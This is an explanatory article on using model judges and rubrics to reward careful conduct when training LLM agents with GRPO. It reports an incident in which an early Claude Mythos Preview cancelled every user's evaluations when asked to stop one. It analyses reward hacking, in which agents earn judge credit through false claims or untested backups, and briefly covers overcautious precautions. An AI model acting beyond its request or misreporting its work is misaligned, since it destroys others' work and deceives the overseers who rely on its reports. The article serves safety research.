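# Model-judge process rewards for careful conduct by language-model agents

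## Outcome rewards, process rewards and model judges

A model-judge process reward is a training score that one language model gives another for how it carried out a task. It applies mainly to agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line, a browser or a database over many steps. Developers usually train agents by checking the end state, for example by running a program's tests. This shows whether the agent completed the task, but not whether it looked before deleting something or kept a copy. A second model, the judge, can read the record of the run and score it against a written list of criteria, the rubric, and the developer can make that score part of the reward.

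An incident at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows what an outcome reward can miss. Ken Huang recounts in the newsletter *Agentic AI* that a researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that no longer produced useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a shorter account of the same event. This happened in ordinary use, with no reward at stake. If the request had been a training task and a script had checked only whether the named evaluation had stopped, the run would have earned the full score, the same score as a run that looked up the right job and stopped only that one.

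Anthropic says such cases are rare. The post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the company's report, which describes "reckless" and excessive measures in pursuit of difficult tasks set by users. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and is roughly level with Mythos Preview on most alignment measures. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic places that model slightly behind Mythos Preview and says that it still sometimes takes such actions.

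### How a score becomes an update

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For an agent, one attempt is a trajectory, which is the full record of a run: the instructions, actions, tool outputs and final answer.

A popular way of turning scores into adjustments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, often about as large as the model in training, to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. If a group has G attempts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is its score minus the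 group's mean μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Take eight runs of one coding task, of which six pass the tests and score 1 and two fail and score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing run has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failing run about −1.73. Every token (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) inherits the advantage of its run. The software then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It does so by maximising, averaged over tokens and runs, the quantity

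$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the run. The clipping removes any incentive to move that ratio further than ε in the rewarded direction, so a single batch of runs cannot change the model too much.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. *AgentMath* (2025) normalises the rewards of whole tool-using trajectories within each group, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does the same with scores from a rule-based verifier. The formula does not depend on where the scores come from, so a model judge can supply them too.

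However, a group provides a training signal only if its scores differ. If all eight runs get the same score, every numerator is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore discards any group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. Equal scores can also hide differences in conduct. The six passing runs above each get +0.58, even if one of them emptied a directory without ever looking inside it. Such carelessness rarely causes harm, so it seldom shows in the end state.

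### Two things called process reward

An outcome-only reward depends only on the end state, while a process reward depends on how the work was done. The term "process reward" covers two arrangements that work quite differently in training.

One method is to score each step separately. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a reward model scores every step of every attempt in a group, the software normalises the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. For example, if a run has three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −2, tokens in the first step get −1, tokens in the second get −1.5, and tokens in the third get −2. The bad step gets the largest penalty, but the harmless steps before it are also penalised.

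The judge can instead give the whole trajectory one score for how the agent worked. This resembles an outcome reward because the score comes at the end and every token in the run shares the same advantage. If an agent makes a backup at its third step and deletes far too much at its twentieth, a low score makes both actions less likely. Only comparison across many runs can distinguish the good action from the bad one, provided that backups are more common in runs that score well.

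The examples in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), suggest that most judging of agents' conduct is of this whole-trajectory kind. The survey classes both arrangements as "process-level" reward, which helps explain why people confuse them. Among its agent examples, Critic Rubrics extracts features of an agent's behaviour from its trajectories and trains a critic on them together with the outcomes. SWE-TRACE breaks software-engineering tasks into observable checkpoints that add up to a reward for the full sequence. Co-ReAct writes a rubric for each step, but uses it to guide the agent's next action during a run.

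Before an agent deletes files, a backup of those files has to exist. A judge that reads one command in isolation cannot tell whether that backup exists, which is a practical reason to score the whole run.

### Origins, 2022 to 2025

In an early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on grade-school math problems. They counted wrong final answers and also "trace errors", meaning correct answers that rested on at least one wrong step. Without a reward model, final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% with feedback on answers alone and 22.3% with imitation of human-written solutions. Trace error rates differed more, at 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for the best model trained with process feedback. These trace error rates are noisy. Depending on whether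 one rater or both had to flag a step, the first could range from 2.1% to 22.8% and the second from 0.5% to 7.1%.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. At OpenAI's request, people marked about 800,000 individual steps as right, wrong or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict those marks. When the reward model picked the best of many candidate solutions, its pick was correct on 78.2% of a set of competition problems. It also beat a reward model trained on final answers at every number of candidates tried. The experiment established a better way to build a scorer, but the researchers deliberately left out the next stage, training the solution-writing model by reinforcement learning.

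*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) applies rubrics to the safety of chat replies. It splits OpenAI's example policy on refusals into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judges the user. A grader model estimates the probability of each proposition, and the reward adds a weighted sum of these estimates directly to an ordinary helpfulness score. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, against 91.7 for training on human feedback. A baseline trained for helpfulness alone already reached 95.8, so part of the advantage over human feedback came from avoiding the excess refusals that human feedback produced. The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size, averaging about 44% across the propositions for the smallest model and 94% for the largest.

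*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to medical and scientific questions. A strong model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, a smaller model judged 16 sampled answers against them, and GRPO used the resulting scores for training. In the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This beat training on a plain one-to-ten rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain is less certain because the same small model judged answers in training and graded the test. Scoring answers by the weighted share of criteria they met was easier to interpret but did somewhat worse.

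Rubric rewards have since spread widely. Chen and colleagues date their use as scalable reward signals to 2025 and 2026, and list applications in medical consultation, legal judgment, long research reports, image generation and tool use. They also describe models that write and revise their own rubrics during training. Much of this work still grades answers. RUBAS (2026) is closer to careful conduct, because it scores an agent's tool use along four dimensions so that training balances safety against helpfulness.

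It is debatable how far the results from mathematics apply to agents. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a 2025 theory paper, proves that under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process feedback, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Any gap seen in practice would then come from the algorithms used. But this result concerns the difficulty of learning, so it offers little help when the outcome score omits what the developer wants. Uesato and colleagues noted that in their data, a wrong arithmetic step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also improves the steps. They warned that in other domains, bad behaviour may help to produce a highly rated outcome. An agent that skips a backup finishes sooner and usually leaves the same end state. The argument for process rewards is therefore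 stronger for agents than for mathematics, but these early experiments provide no direct evidence about agents that change real systems.

### What careful conduct consists of

For an agent with access to files, databases or running jobs, most of what a conduct rubric would ask comes down to four precautions:

- Inspect the current state before changing it. In the Mythos Preview case, that means listing the running evaluations and whose they are.
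- Back up whatever a command will overwrite or delete, in a place that the command cannot reach.
- Test on a copy, or in a mode that prints the planned changes without making them.
- Limit the blast radius, which is how much could be damaged if the action turned out to be wrong. A command that names one job has a smaller blast radius than one that matches every job of that type.

All four precautions usually leave evidence in the trajectory, so a judge can check whether the agent took them. It is harder to judge whether a precaution was needed. Backing up a temporary file that the agent itself created a minute earlier before deleting it is overcautious, but skipping a backup that the situation called for is careless even if no harm follows. Gunjal and colleagues found that applying one fixed list of generic criteria to every question worked less well than writing criteria for each question.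 If the same is true of conduct, the four precautions are a starting point, and a person or model has to spell out what each means for a given task.

Whether to train on such a score depends first on how often the judge is right, and then on the cost of judging and what the score adds to outcome-only reward. The judge can let careless runs through or mark down acceptable ones. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Cameron R. Wolfe lists known weaknesses of model judges that are relevant to both errors, including a bias toward longer answers and difficulty judging problems they could not solve themselves. Judging also adds the cost of running a model over every long trajectory in every group. Uesato and colleagues would use outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and a developer can often make the measure more complete. In the case of the cancelled evaluations,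 a script could also have checked that everyone else's were still running.

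## A conduct rubric applied to two runs of a database clean-up

In this constructed example, a company's customer database contains 212 accounts that its developers created for testing. All have e-mail addresses at one internal domain and names that begin with "test". An agent has instructions to remove them.

In run A, the agent first queries the server to find out which database it is using. It counts the accounts at the internal domain, finds 212 and reads a few of them. It dumps the accounts table to separate storage, restores the dump into an empty scratch database and checks that the row counts match. It tries the deletion on that copy. It then deletes the accounts from the real table inside a transaction (a group of changes that the database can undo together until the agent commits them). It commits after seeing that the deletion affected 212 rows.

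Run B sends a single command that deletes every account whose name begins with "test". No real customer has a name like Testa or Tester, so the command removes the same 212 rows as Run A. A script that compares the final table with the correct one gives both runs full marks.

### Scoring the two runs

A conduct rubric for this task could have six criteria. Four describe precautions and have positive weights: the agent inspected the current state (3), made a verified backup (3), tested on a copy (2) and limited the scope (2). The other two describe faults and have negative weights: the agent acted outside the request (−4) or asked for needless confirmation (−2). For each criterion, the judge sets g to 1 if it finds the description true of the run and to 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that turns these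 marks into a reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A run's score is the total weight of the precautions it takes and the faults it avoids, divided by 16, the sum of all the weights. Run A takes all four precautions and avoids both faults, so it scores (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2)/16 = 16/16. Run B takes no precautions but avoids both faults by staying within the request and asking no needless questions, so it scores (4 + 2)/16 = 6/16, or 0.375.

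If a GRPO group has four runs like A and four like B, all eight get the same outcome score and provide no training signal. Their conduct scores have a mean of 0.6875 and a standard deviation of 0.3125, so each careful run gets an advantage of +1 and each careless run gets −1.

An agent that did nothing would also score 6/16, since it would commit neither fault. The conduct score therefore cannot be the whole reward. The formula also lets precautions offset faults. A run that takes all four precautions and then deletes an unrelated table scores 12/16, twice Run B's score.

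### Evidence for each criterion

The judge needs evidence in the trajectory for each mark. A program can check the factual part of that evidence. The rest depends on how the facts fit the situation.

| Criterion | Evidence in the trajectory | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected state (3) | Queries for the database name and the matching rows, with their outputs | The queries succeeded before the first deletion | Whether they covered the real risks and the agent used the results |
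| Verified backup (3) | A dump, then a restore with matching row counts | The dump file exists, predates the deletion and restores | Whether the situation called for a backup |
| Tested on a copy (2) | The same deletion, run first on the scratch database | The two commands match and the first one ran elsewhere | Whether the copy was similar enough to the real table |
| Limited scope (2) | A filter on the internal domain, a transaction and a row count before the commit | The number of deleted rows equals the earlier count | Whether the filter matched the request |
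| Acted outside the request (−4) | A command that changes anything except the test accounts | The rest of the database is the same before and after | Whether an extra change was a necessary part of the job |
| Needless confirmation (−2) | A question to the user | The agent asked a question and waited | Whether the instructions already answered it |

Where a program can settle a question, it is usually a better choice than the judge, because confident wording in the agent's messages cannot influence it. The developer can pass the program's results to the judge, which then only has to decide the questions in the last column. The program should compare contents as well as check that a dump file exists, since an agent could fake the precaution with an empty one.

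The agent's own statements are weak evidence of what it did. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where leaving out a required action earns the same criterion reward as performing it. If Run B had ended with a message that it had taken care to protect the data, and the judge had accepted this as a backup, its score would have risen from 6/16 to 9/16. That mistake would also have reduced the advantage of runs in the same group that did make a backup. *MetaRubric* warns that repeatedly giving such credit can reinforce generic statements in place of the required actions.

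The wording of a criterion also matters. "Made a verified backup" combines two requirements, and judges often give credit when only one is met. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used in training gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. In 32.9% of them, the judge gave credit for meeting only one of a criterion's two requirements. These cases were answers to medical and scientific questions, but a judge could likewise give credit for a verified backup when the agent made a dump and never tried to restore it. It would be safer to give 1 point for a dump that exists and 2 points for a successful restore. In another 17.9% of the cases, the judge inferred a claim that the response never stated. A judge of conduct could similarly infer that an agent had looked at the rows because it deleted the right ones.

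It also helps to give the judge information that the agent does not have. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about scientific documents, and only the judge saw the source passage. For the database task, the judge could have the correct list of 212 accounts, the server's own command log and a note that the database is live.

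Bhattarai and colleagues also calculate how far errors on separate criteria cancel out. If the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the total score is the variance for one criterion divided by an effective number of criteria:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k |w_k|\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2} = \frac{16^2}{46} \approx 5.6$$

The first part is their formula, with absolute values added because two of the weights are negative. With six criteria, 5.6 is close to the maximum of 6. However, shared errors do not cancel. A false summary that misleads the judge will probably cause errors on inspection, backup and testing at once, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

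### Why criteria must depend on the task

Suppose the same agent has to delete a scratch file it wrote a minute ago and can recreate with one command. Under the rubric above, a run that just deletes the named file scores 8/16, with 2 points for limited scope and 6 for avoiding the faults. A run that inspects the file, backs it up, restores the backup and rehearses the deletion scores 16/16, so training on this score would teach the agent to waste effort on unnecessary precautions.

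A better rubric for the scratch file would drop inspection, backup and testing, and add a negative criterion (−2) for unnecessary precautions. The direct deletion would then score 10/10 and the elaborate one 8/10. The choice between the two rubrics should depend on whether anyone could recreate the data, whose data it is and how much a mistaken command could affect. Whether a confirmation is "needless" also depends on the situation. If the instructions do not make clear which accounts are test accounts, asking the user is good conduct.

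*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) supports using task-specific criteria for agents. In its system, a language model reads the task description and writes five scoring dimensions, each with a description of five levels. On web-browsing tasks, the best version's scores correlated at 0.79 with expert rankings. Two judges with fixed or pre-trained criteria reached 0.54 and 0.61, and a judge without a rubric reached 0.64. The new system also scored every step separately and filtered out runs that failed on a single dimension, so the better criteria do not explain the whole difference.

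Ding saves money by reusing one rubric for all tasks of the same type. This could work badly for judging conduct, because "delete rows from a table" describes the task whether the table is in the customer database or a scratch copy of it. The system would have to treat these as different types, or the rubric would need conditions such as "if the data cannot be recreated".

Whoever writes the rubric also needs a good reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on rubrics from several sources and tested them on 1,000 medical conversations. The models scored 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer, 34.8% with human-written rubrics and 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer. For a database task, the nearest equivalent would be a record of a careful engineer doing the same job.

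Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *HaPRL* for agents that search large images by zooming in. They recorded how people searched for the answers to 1,104 questions and gave the judge a summary of the human search for the same image. The judge used the summary to identify what evidence the question required, but the agent didn't have to copy each movement. This would suit judging conduct, since there is often more than one safe way to delete something.

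### Combining conduct with task success

Two more constructed runs help compare the options. Run C takes all the precautions of Run A, but its filter misses 40 of the test accounts. Run D deletes immediately with a loose pattern and removes some real customers. Both fail the task. Run C scores 16/16 for conduct, while Run D scores 2/16, earning its 2 points for not asking a needless question.

The table shows the reward for each run under four rules. The numbers in brackets are the GRPO advantages if these four runs form a group.

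| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Outcome plus conduct | 2 (+1.29) | 1.375 (+0.37) | 1 (−0.18) | 0.125 (−1.47) |
| Outcome times conduct | 1 (+1.61) | 0.375 (+0.08) | 0 (−0.84) | 0 (−0.84) |
| Outcome plus conduct, but zero without a verified backup | 2 (+1.51) | 0 (−0.90) | 1 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.90) |

Adding the two scores gives all four runs different rewards, which is useful, but Run B still has a positive advantage because the failures lower the average. If the developer multiplies the conduct score by more than 1.6 before adding it, Run C gets a higher reward than Run B. That may be the right order for the database, because someone can delete the remaining 40 accounts tomorrow, whereas Run B could have permanently deleted customer accounts. It would be a mistake in mathematics, where a wrong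 answer is of little use however good the reasoning looks.

If the conduct score is added to the outcome reward, the agent may collect conduct points and neglect the task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers and added a judge's score for each turn, at half the weight of the outcome. The judge's scores kept rising, but the outcome scores fell after about 30 of the 50 training updates. By the end of training, 44.1% of runs hit their budget limit before finishing, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training. The agent made about 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 after outcome-only training, and often kept gathering evidence without delivering a result. Its overall task score was 0.334, compared with 0.413 for outcome-only training. An agent rewarded for care with a database could similarly keep counting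 rows and checking backups without finishing the clean-up.

Zhao and colleagues got better results by reducing the weight of the judge's score to zero between updates 20 and 30. The overall score rose to 0.447, and only 6.2% of runs hit the limit. The agent kept inspecting the footage after the reward for doing so ended, but inspection probably helps with editing a film. Making a backup rarely helps an agent delete the right rows, so there is less reason to expect it to keep making backups once the conduct reward ends.

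Adding process scores to the outcome reward has also caused problems in experiments on mathematics and code. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), adding averaged process scores led to severe reward hacking, and test accuracy fell below that of outcome-only GRPO. Using the process scores to choose which runs to train on worked better. *ReCode* (2025) reports that a simple sum let a coding model raise its process score without writing better code, so it gives the process reward only to programs that pass their tests. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on small budgets, likewise recommends making the reward depend on correctness once a model starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

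Multiplying the scores has this effect. Chen, Niu and colleagues used it for image search, and all four models were more accurate on all six tests than with outcome-only training. Averaged over the tests, the judged search quality of correct answers rose by 2.78 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.08 points for outcome-only training. On the hardest test, outcome-only training raised accuracy by 28.6% but lowered search quality by 8.4%.

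Multiplication is weak for training conduct because it treats all failed runs alike, and careless failures are often the most harmful runs. Run C made a backup and Run D deleted customers, yet both get −0.84, so training discourages Run C's precautions as strongly as Run D's recklessness. If every run in a group fails, the agent learns nothing from that group. Multiplication also penalizes an agent that rightly stops after finding it is on the wrong database, unless the outcome check counts that as success.

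*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a compromise, tested on mathematics. Each failed run gets a bonus based on its process score minus the average process score of all failed runs. If this method were applied to raw conduct scores, Run C would get a bonus of about +0.44 and Run D about −0.44. Training could then favor Run C over Run D, while the bonuses for failed runs would average zero.

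A hard floor is for criteria that no amount of other good behaviour should offset. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the content part of the rule sets the whole reward to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) sets the rubric score to zero if the response breaks any of a special set of constraints. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed serious fault cancels the credit from both the final answer and the rubric. In *RUBAS*, which does train tool-using agents, the penalty for breaking a strict criterion affects only one dimension of the score.

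The floor in the table gives Run B a clearly negative advantage and Run C a positive one. But Runs B and D now both score zero, although only D deleted customers. Once a run has missed the backup, nothing it does afterwards can change its reward, so the rule gives the agent no reason to limit the damage. Early in training, many groups may also have no run that makes a verified backup, and these groups would provide no signal.

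A hard floor also makes judging errors more harmful. If the judge wrongly concludes that no backup was made, a perfect run loses 3/16 of its conduct score under the ordinary formula and its entire reward under the floor. With three essential criteria and a 5% chance of wrongly failing each, about 14% of perfect runs would get nothing, assuming independent errors. Hard floors are therefore safest for facts that a program can check, such as whether the dump restores. It is better to decide whether a backup is necessary when writing the rubric than to leave it to a judge whose mistake would cancel the reward.

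The choice of weights also matters less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all runs succeed, multiplying the conduct score by 0.1 or by 10 leaves the advantages unchanged. If seven of eight successful runs score 16/16 and the judge wrongly marks the eighth down for a needless question, that run gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been marked down for deleting an unrelated table. *GDPO* (2026) addresses a related problem. In a group of two runs, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as 0 and 2, so GRPO can fail to distinguish doing well on one reward from doing well on both. *GDPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them. This keeps more combinations distinct, but small judging errors can still produce large differences in advantage when the conduct scores in a group are nearly equal.

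### Separate criteria or one overall judgement

The formula above needs a separate mark for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a single overall rating instead. When they scored criteria separately, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of common mistakes 0.9. They note that such fixed weighted sums "can be brittle" and difficult to tune.

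Overall judgements probably gave better results partly because they can account for how criteria interact. If Run A had restored its dump into a scratch database but never rehearsed the deletion there, a person would probably consider the missing rehearsal minor, because the backup was known to work. The weighted sum always deducts the full 2 points for skipping the rehearsal.

Even so, there are good reasons to prefer separate marks for conduct. They show the developer which precaution the judge thought was missing, and someone can check that claim against the trajectory. Programs can assign some of the marks without a judge. An overall rating also makes it easier for the judge to overlook the risk taken in Run B because the end state was good. Gunjal and colleagues did not test agents or run controlled experiments on reward hacking, so their comparison provides little evidence about these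 advantages. Separate marks do take more compute if each one needs its own call to the judge.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) falls between the two. It groups related criteria into dimensions, and the judge gives one verdict for each dimension. A dimension counts only if the response meets all its criteria and does not trigger a "failure clause", which names a fault that nothing else in the dimension can offset. In the database task, one dimension could require a dump made before the deletion and a successful restore from it, with a failure clause for storing the only copy where the deletion command could reach it. An agent could not make up for a useless backup by writing a longer report. But an agent that had begun to make backups without yet testing them would earn nothing for that improvement.

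## Why outcome-only reward teaches little about rare harms

In the clean-up example, Run B deleted every account whose name began with "test" and got full marks because no real customer had such a name. Suppose the training environment now simulates a live database with customers signing up at random, and that in any given run there is a probability p = 1/5,000 that somebody called Tester signs up just before the deletion. A careless run like B would then delete that customer, but a careful run like A never would, because it filters on the internal domain. The outcome script deducts a penalty L if a real customer is missing.

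Carelessness also saves effort, which training often rewards. A developer may penalise the agent for tokens or tool calls, or fail runs that exceed a time limit. GRPO can favour short runs even without such rules. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) notes that GRPO divides each run's contribution by its length, so a token in a short successful run is reinforced more strongly than a token in a long one. Let c be the total reward a run gains by skipping the precautions.

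### How often harm appears in a group

In a GRPO group of eight careless runs, the probability that at least one does harm is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^8 \approx 0.0016$$

or 0.16%, which is one group in 625. The other groups have equal scores and so provide no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups "silent". Using recorded success rates on 215,608 math problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. For the careless database runs, the figure is 99.84%.

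They also calculate how large a group must be for its average update to reach 95% of the average update from an unlimited group. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time needs 69 attempts. For an event with a probability of 1 in 5,000, their approximate formula gives about 12,500 attempts, but they warn that it underestimates the number needed at such extreme probabilities.

Even the one group in 625 that contains a harmful run teaches the agent little about precautions. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the harmful run's negative advantage balances the positive advantages of the other seven. Because all eight runs skipped the precautions, the penalty for skipping them in the harmful run is cancelled by the reinforcement in the others. The update discourages only what was different about the harmful run. To learn about precautions, the agent needs groups that contain both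 careful and careless runs.

If a group has four careless and four careful runs and c is 0.01, no harm occurs in 99.92% of such groups, so the careless runs score 1 and the careful ones 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation 0.005, which gives the careless runs an advantage of +1 and the careful runs −1. The advantages would be the same if c were 0.5, so even a tiny reward for speed pushes the agent towards carelessness as strongly as a large one would.

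### Why a larger penalty does not help

Suppose that one run in a group of n does harm and the others all score alike. The harmful run's score is L(n−1)/n below the mean, and the standard deviation is L√(n−1)/n. Its advantage is

$$A_{\text{harm}} = \frac{-L(n-1)/n}{L\sqrt{n-1}/n} = -\sqrt{n-1}$$

The penalty cancels out. For n = 8 the harmful run gets −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, whether the agent deleted one customer or the whole table. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it calculates the standard deviation, which gives −2.47.)

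When one of the four careless runs in the mixed group does harm, the four have an average advantage of about −0.38, provided the penalty L is much larger than c. This happens in only 0.08% of groups. In the rest, each careless run has an advantage of +1, so the overall average for careless runs is about +0.999 however large the penalty is. That average would turn negative only if one of the four careless runs did harm in more than about 73% of groups.

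Data from ordinary training shows the same pattern in a milder form. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that a set of hard prompts produced a usable update 2.14 times per training run on average, compared with 5.26 times for easy prompts. When a hard prompt produced a usable update, normalisation scaled it up by about 17% more than it did for an easy prompt. The main difference between hard and easy prompts was how often the runs in a group differed at all.

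### How many runs are needed without normalisation

One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes this in a variant called Dr. GRPO, because the division gives extra weight to questions that are almost always right or almost always wrong. Without the division, the size of the penalty affects training. Carelessness changes the average reward by c − pL. If L = 10,000c, the expected penalty pL is 2c, so carelessness lowers the average reward by c, and training should discourage it on average.

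However, the reward is very noisy. The standard deviation of a single careless run's reward is about L√p, or 141c. Averaging over N careless runs reduces this to a standard error of 2c/√(pN). For the average loss of c to stand two standard errors from zero,

$$c = 2\cdot\frac{2c}{\sqrt{pN}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{16}{p} = 80{,}000$$

Counting harms gives the same result. In 80,000 careless runs there are 16 harms on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The saved effort is worth 80,000c, which offsets 8 harms, so the expected number is two standard deviations above the break-even point. After only 1,000 careless runs, there is an 82% chance that no harm has occurred, in which case carelessness has earned more reward than care would have.

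A larger penalty increases the noise along with the signal. If pL = kc, the requirement becomes 4k²/((k−1)²p) careless runs, which never falls below 4/p:

| Penalty L | Expected loss from harm, pL | Careless runs needed | Expected harms among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500c | 1.5c | 180,000 | 36 |
| 10,000c | 2c | 80,000 | 16 |
| 50,000c | 10c | about 24,700 | 5 |
| Without limit | Without limit | 20,000 | 4 |

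GRPO's clipping would also cancel much of the effect of a penalty as large as 50,000c.

A developer who trains on 1,000 runs per update could collect 80,000 runs in 80 updates. But that estimate is optimistic because it assumes that careful and careless runs differ in only one respect. Real runs differ in hundreds, and training would have to identify the one that mattered from only 16 harmful runs. The estimate also covers only one type of harm. An agent that edits files, restarts servers and changes permissions can cause many others, each with a low probability.

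Some of the difficulty comes from the training algorithm. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) studied agents that had to choose a partner when most candidates would never cooperate. Methods that follow the gradient, as GRPO does, struggled because the rare events provided little gradient information. An evolution strategy, which tries variants of a whole policy and keeps the better ones, was unaffected by rarity. However, the rare event in this study was an opportunity to earn a reward, and no algorithm can learn from a harm that never occurs in its runs.

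### The same runs with a judge

Suppose a model judge reads each trajectory and flags the ones it considers careless, catching 83% of careless runs and wrongly flagging 5% of careful ones. In a group with four of each, it would flag more careless runs than careful ones 99.4% of the time. Two runs of each kind would be enough to tell them apart by the same two-standard-error test, although the test is rough for such small samples. So few runs are enough because half of all runs are careless, even though only one careless run in 5,000 does harm.

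*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of GRPO with an unreliable grader. The direction of training depends on J, the share of good runs the grader accepts minus the share of bad runs it accepts. The judge here accepts 95% of good runs and 17% of bad runs, so J is 0.78. The average gap in advantage between good and bad runs is J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If half the runs are careless, the gap is 1.57, compared with 2 for a judge that makes no errors, so training with this judge pushes towards careful conduct about 79% as strongly.

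In their model, grading errors merely slow training when J is positive, but let bad runs take over when J is negative. When they deliberately corrupted grades on Python tasks, the switch occurred close to J = 0. The slowdown is most noticeable late in training. If the grader sometimes rejects good runs, the share of bad runs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t².

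The judge's score also has to outweigh c, the extra reward that careless runs earn for speed. If a run earns w for not being flagged, careful runs earn on average 0.78w more from the judge than careless ones, so they earn more in total once w exceeds about 1.28c. This threshold does not depend on how rare harm is, so the developer can set w before any accident happens. But this also means that the developer cannot tell from the training data whether w is too high or too low.

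A result about reward models supports using a less accurate but more informative score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward leads to slow training if it barely separates the model's likely outputs. The minimum training time scales with the inverse cube root of the reward variance across those outputs. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes harm, half of the runs are careless, and the judge flags the careless ones. With a penalty of 1 for each harm or flag, the variance is about 0.0001 for the harm penalty and 0.25 for the judge's flags.

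Their theorem assumes exact gradients, so this problem exists in addition to sampling noise. In some of their experiments, training on a proxy reward led to better performance than training on the true reward because the proxy's scores differed more between outputs. They also note that a less accurate reward is more prone to reward hacking.

### Random and systematic errors

Without normalisation, the outcome reward is right on average but very noisy, and more runs reduce the noise. The judge's scores are much less noisy but can be biased. If the judge consistently misjudges one kind of run, more runs reinforce the mistake.

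Suppose carelessness does an average harm of c per run, and the judge's score overstates or understates this harm by b. The outcome reward's standard error is 2c/√(pN), which equals b when N = 4c²/(pb²). By this rough comparison, outcome reward becomes more accurate than the judge after 20,000 careless runs if the judge is off by c, and after 80,000 if it is off by only c/2.

The effect of training depends heavily on which careless runs the judge misses. Rad and colleagues assume that errors fall at random among bad runs. Suppose instead that in all of the 17% the judge misses, the agent writes a dump file, never tests it and reports a "verified backup". The judge accepts every run of this kind but only 95% of careful runs. J for telling these two apart is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training favours the false report over the real backup. The false report also takes less effort. Overall J measured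 before training would still be 0.78, and the problem would grow as the agent gave up the more obvious forms of carelessness.

Rad and colleagues note that error rates can drift as the model and the grader change. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this with a weak judge on medical questions. During training, the share of newly awarded credit that stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

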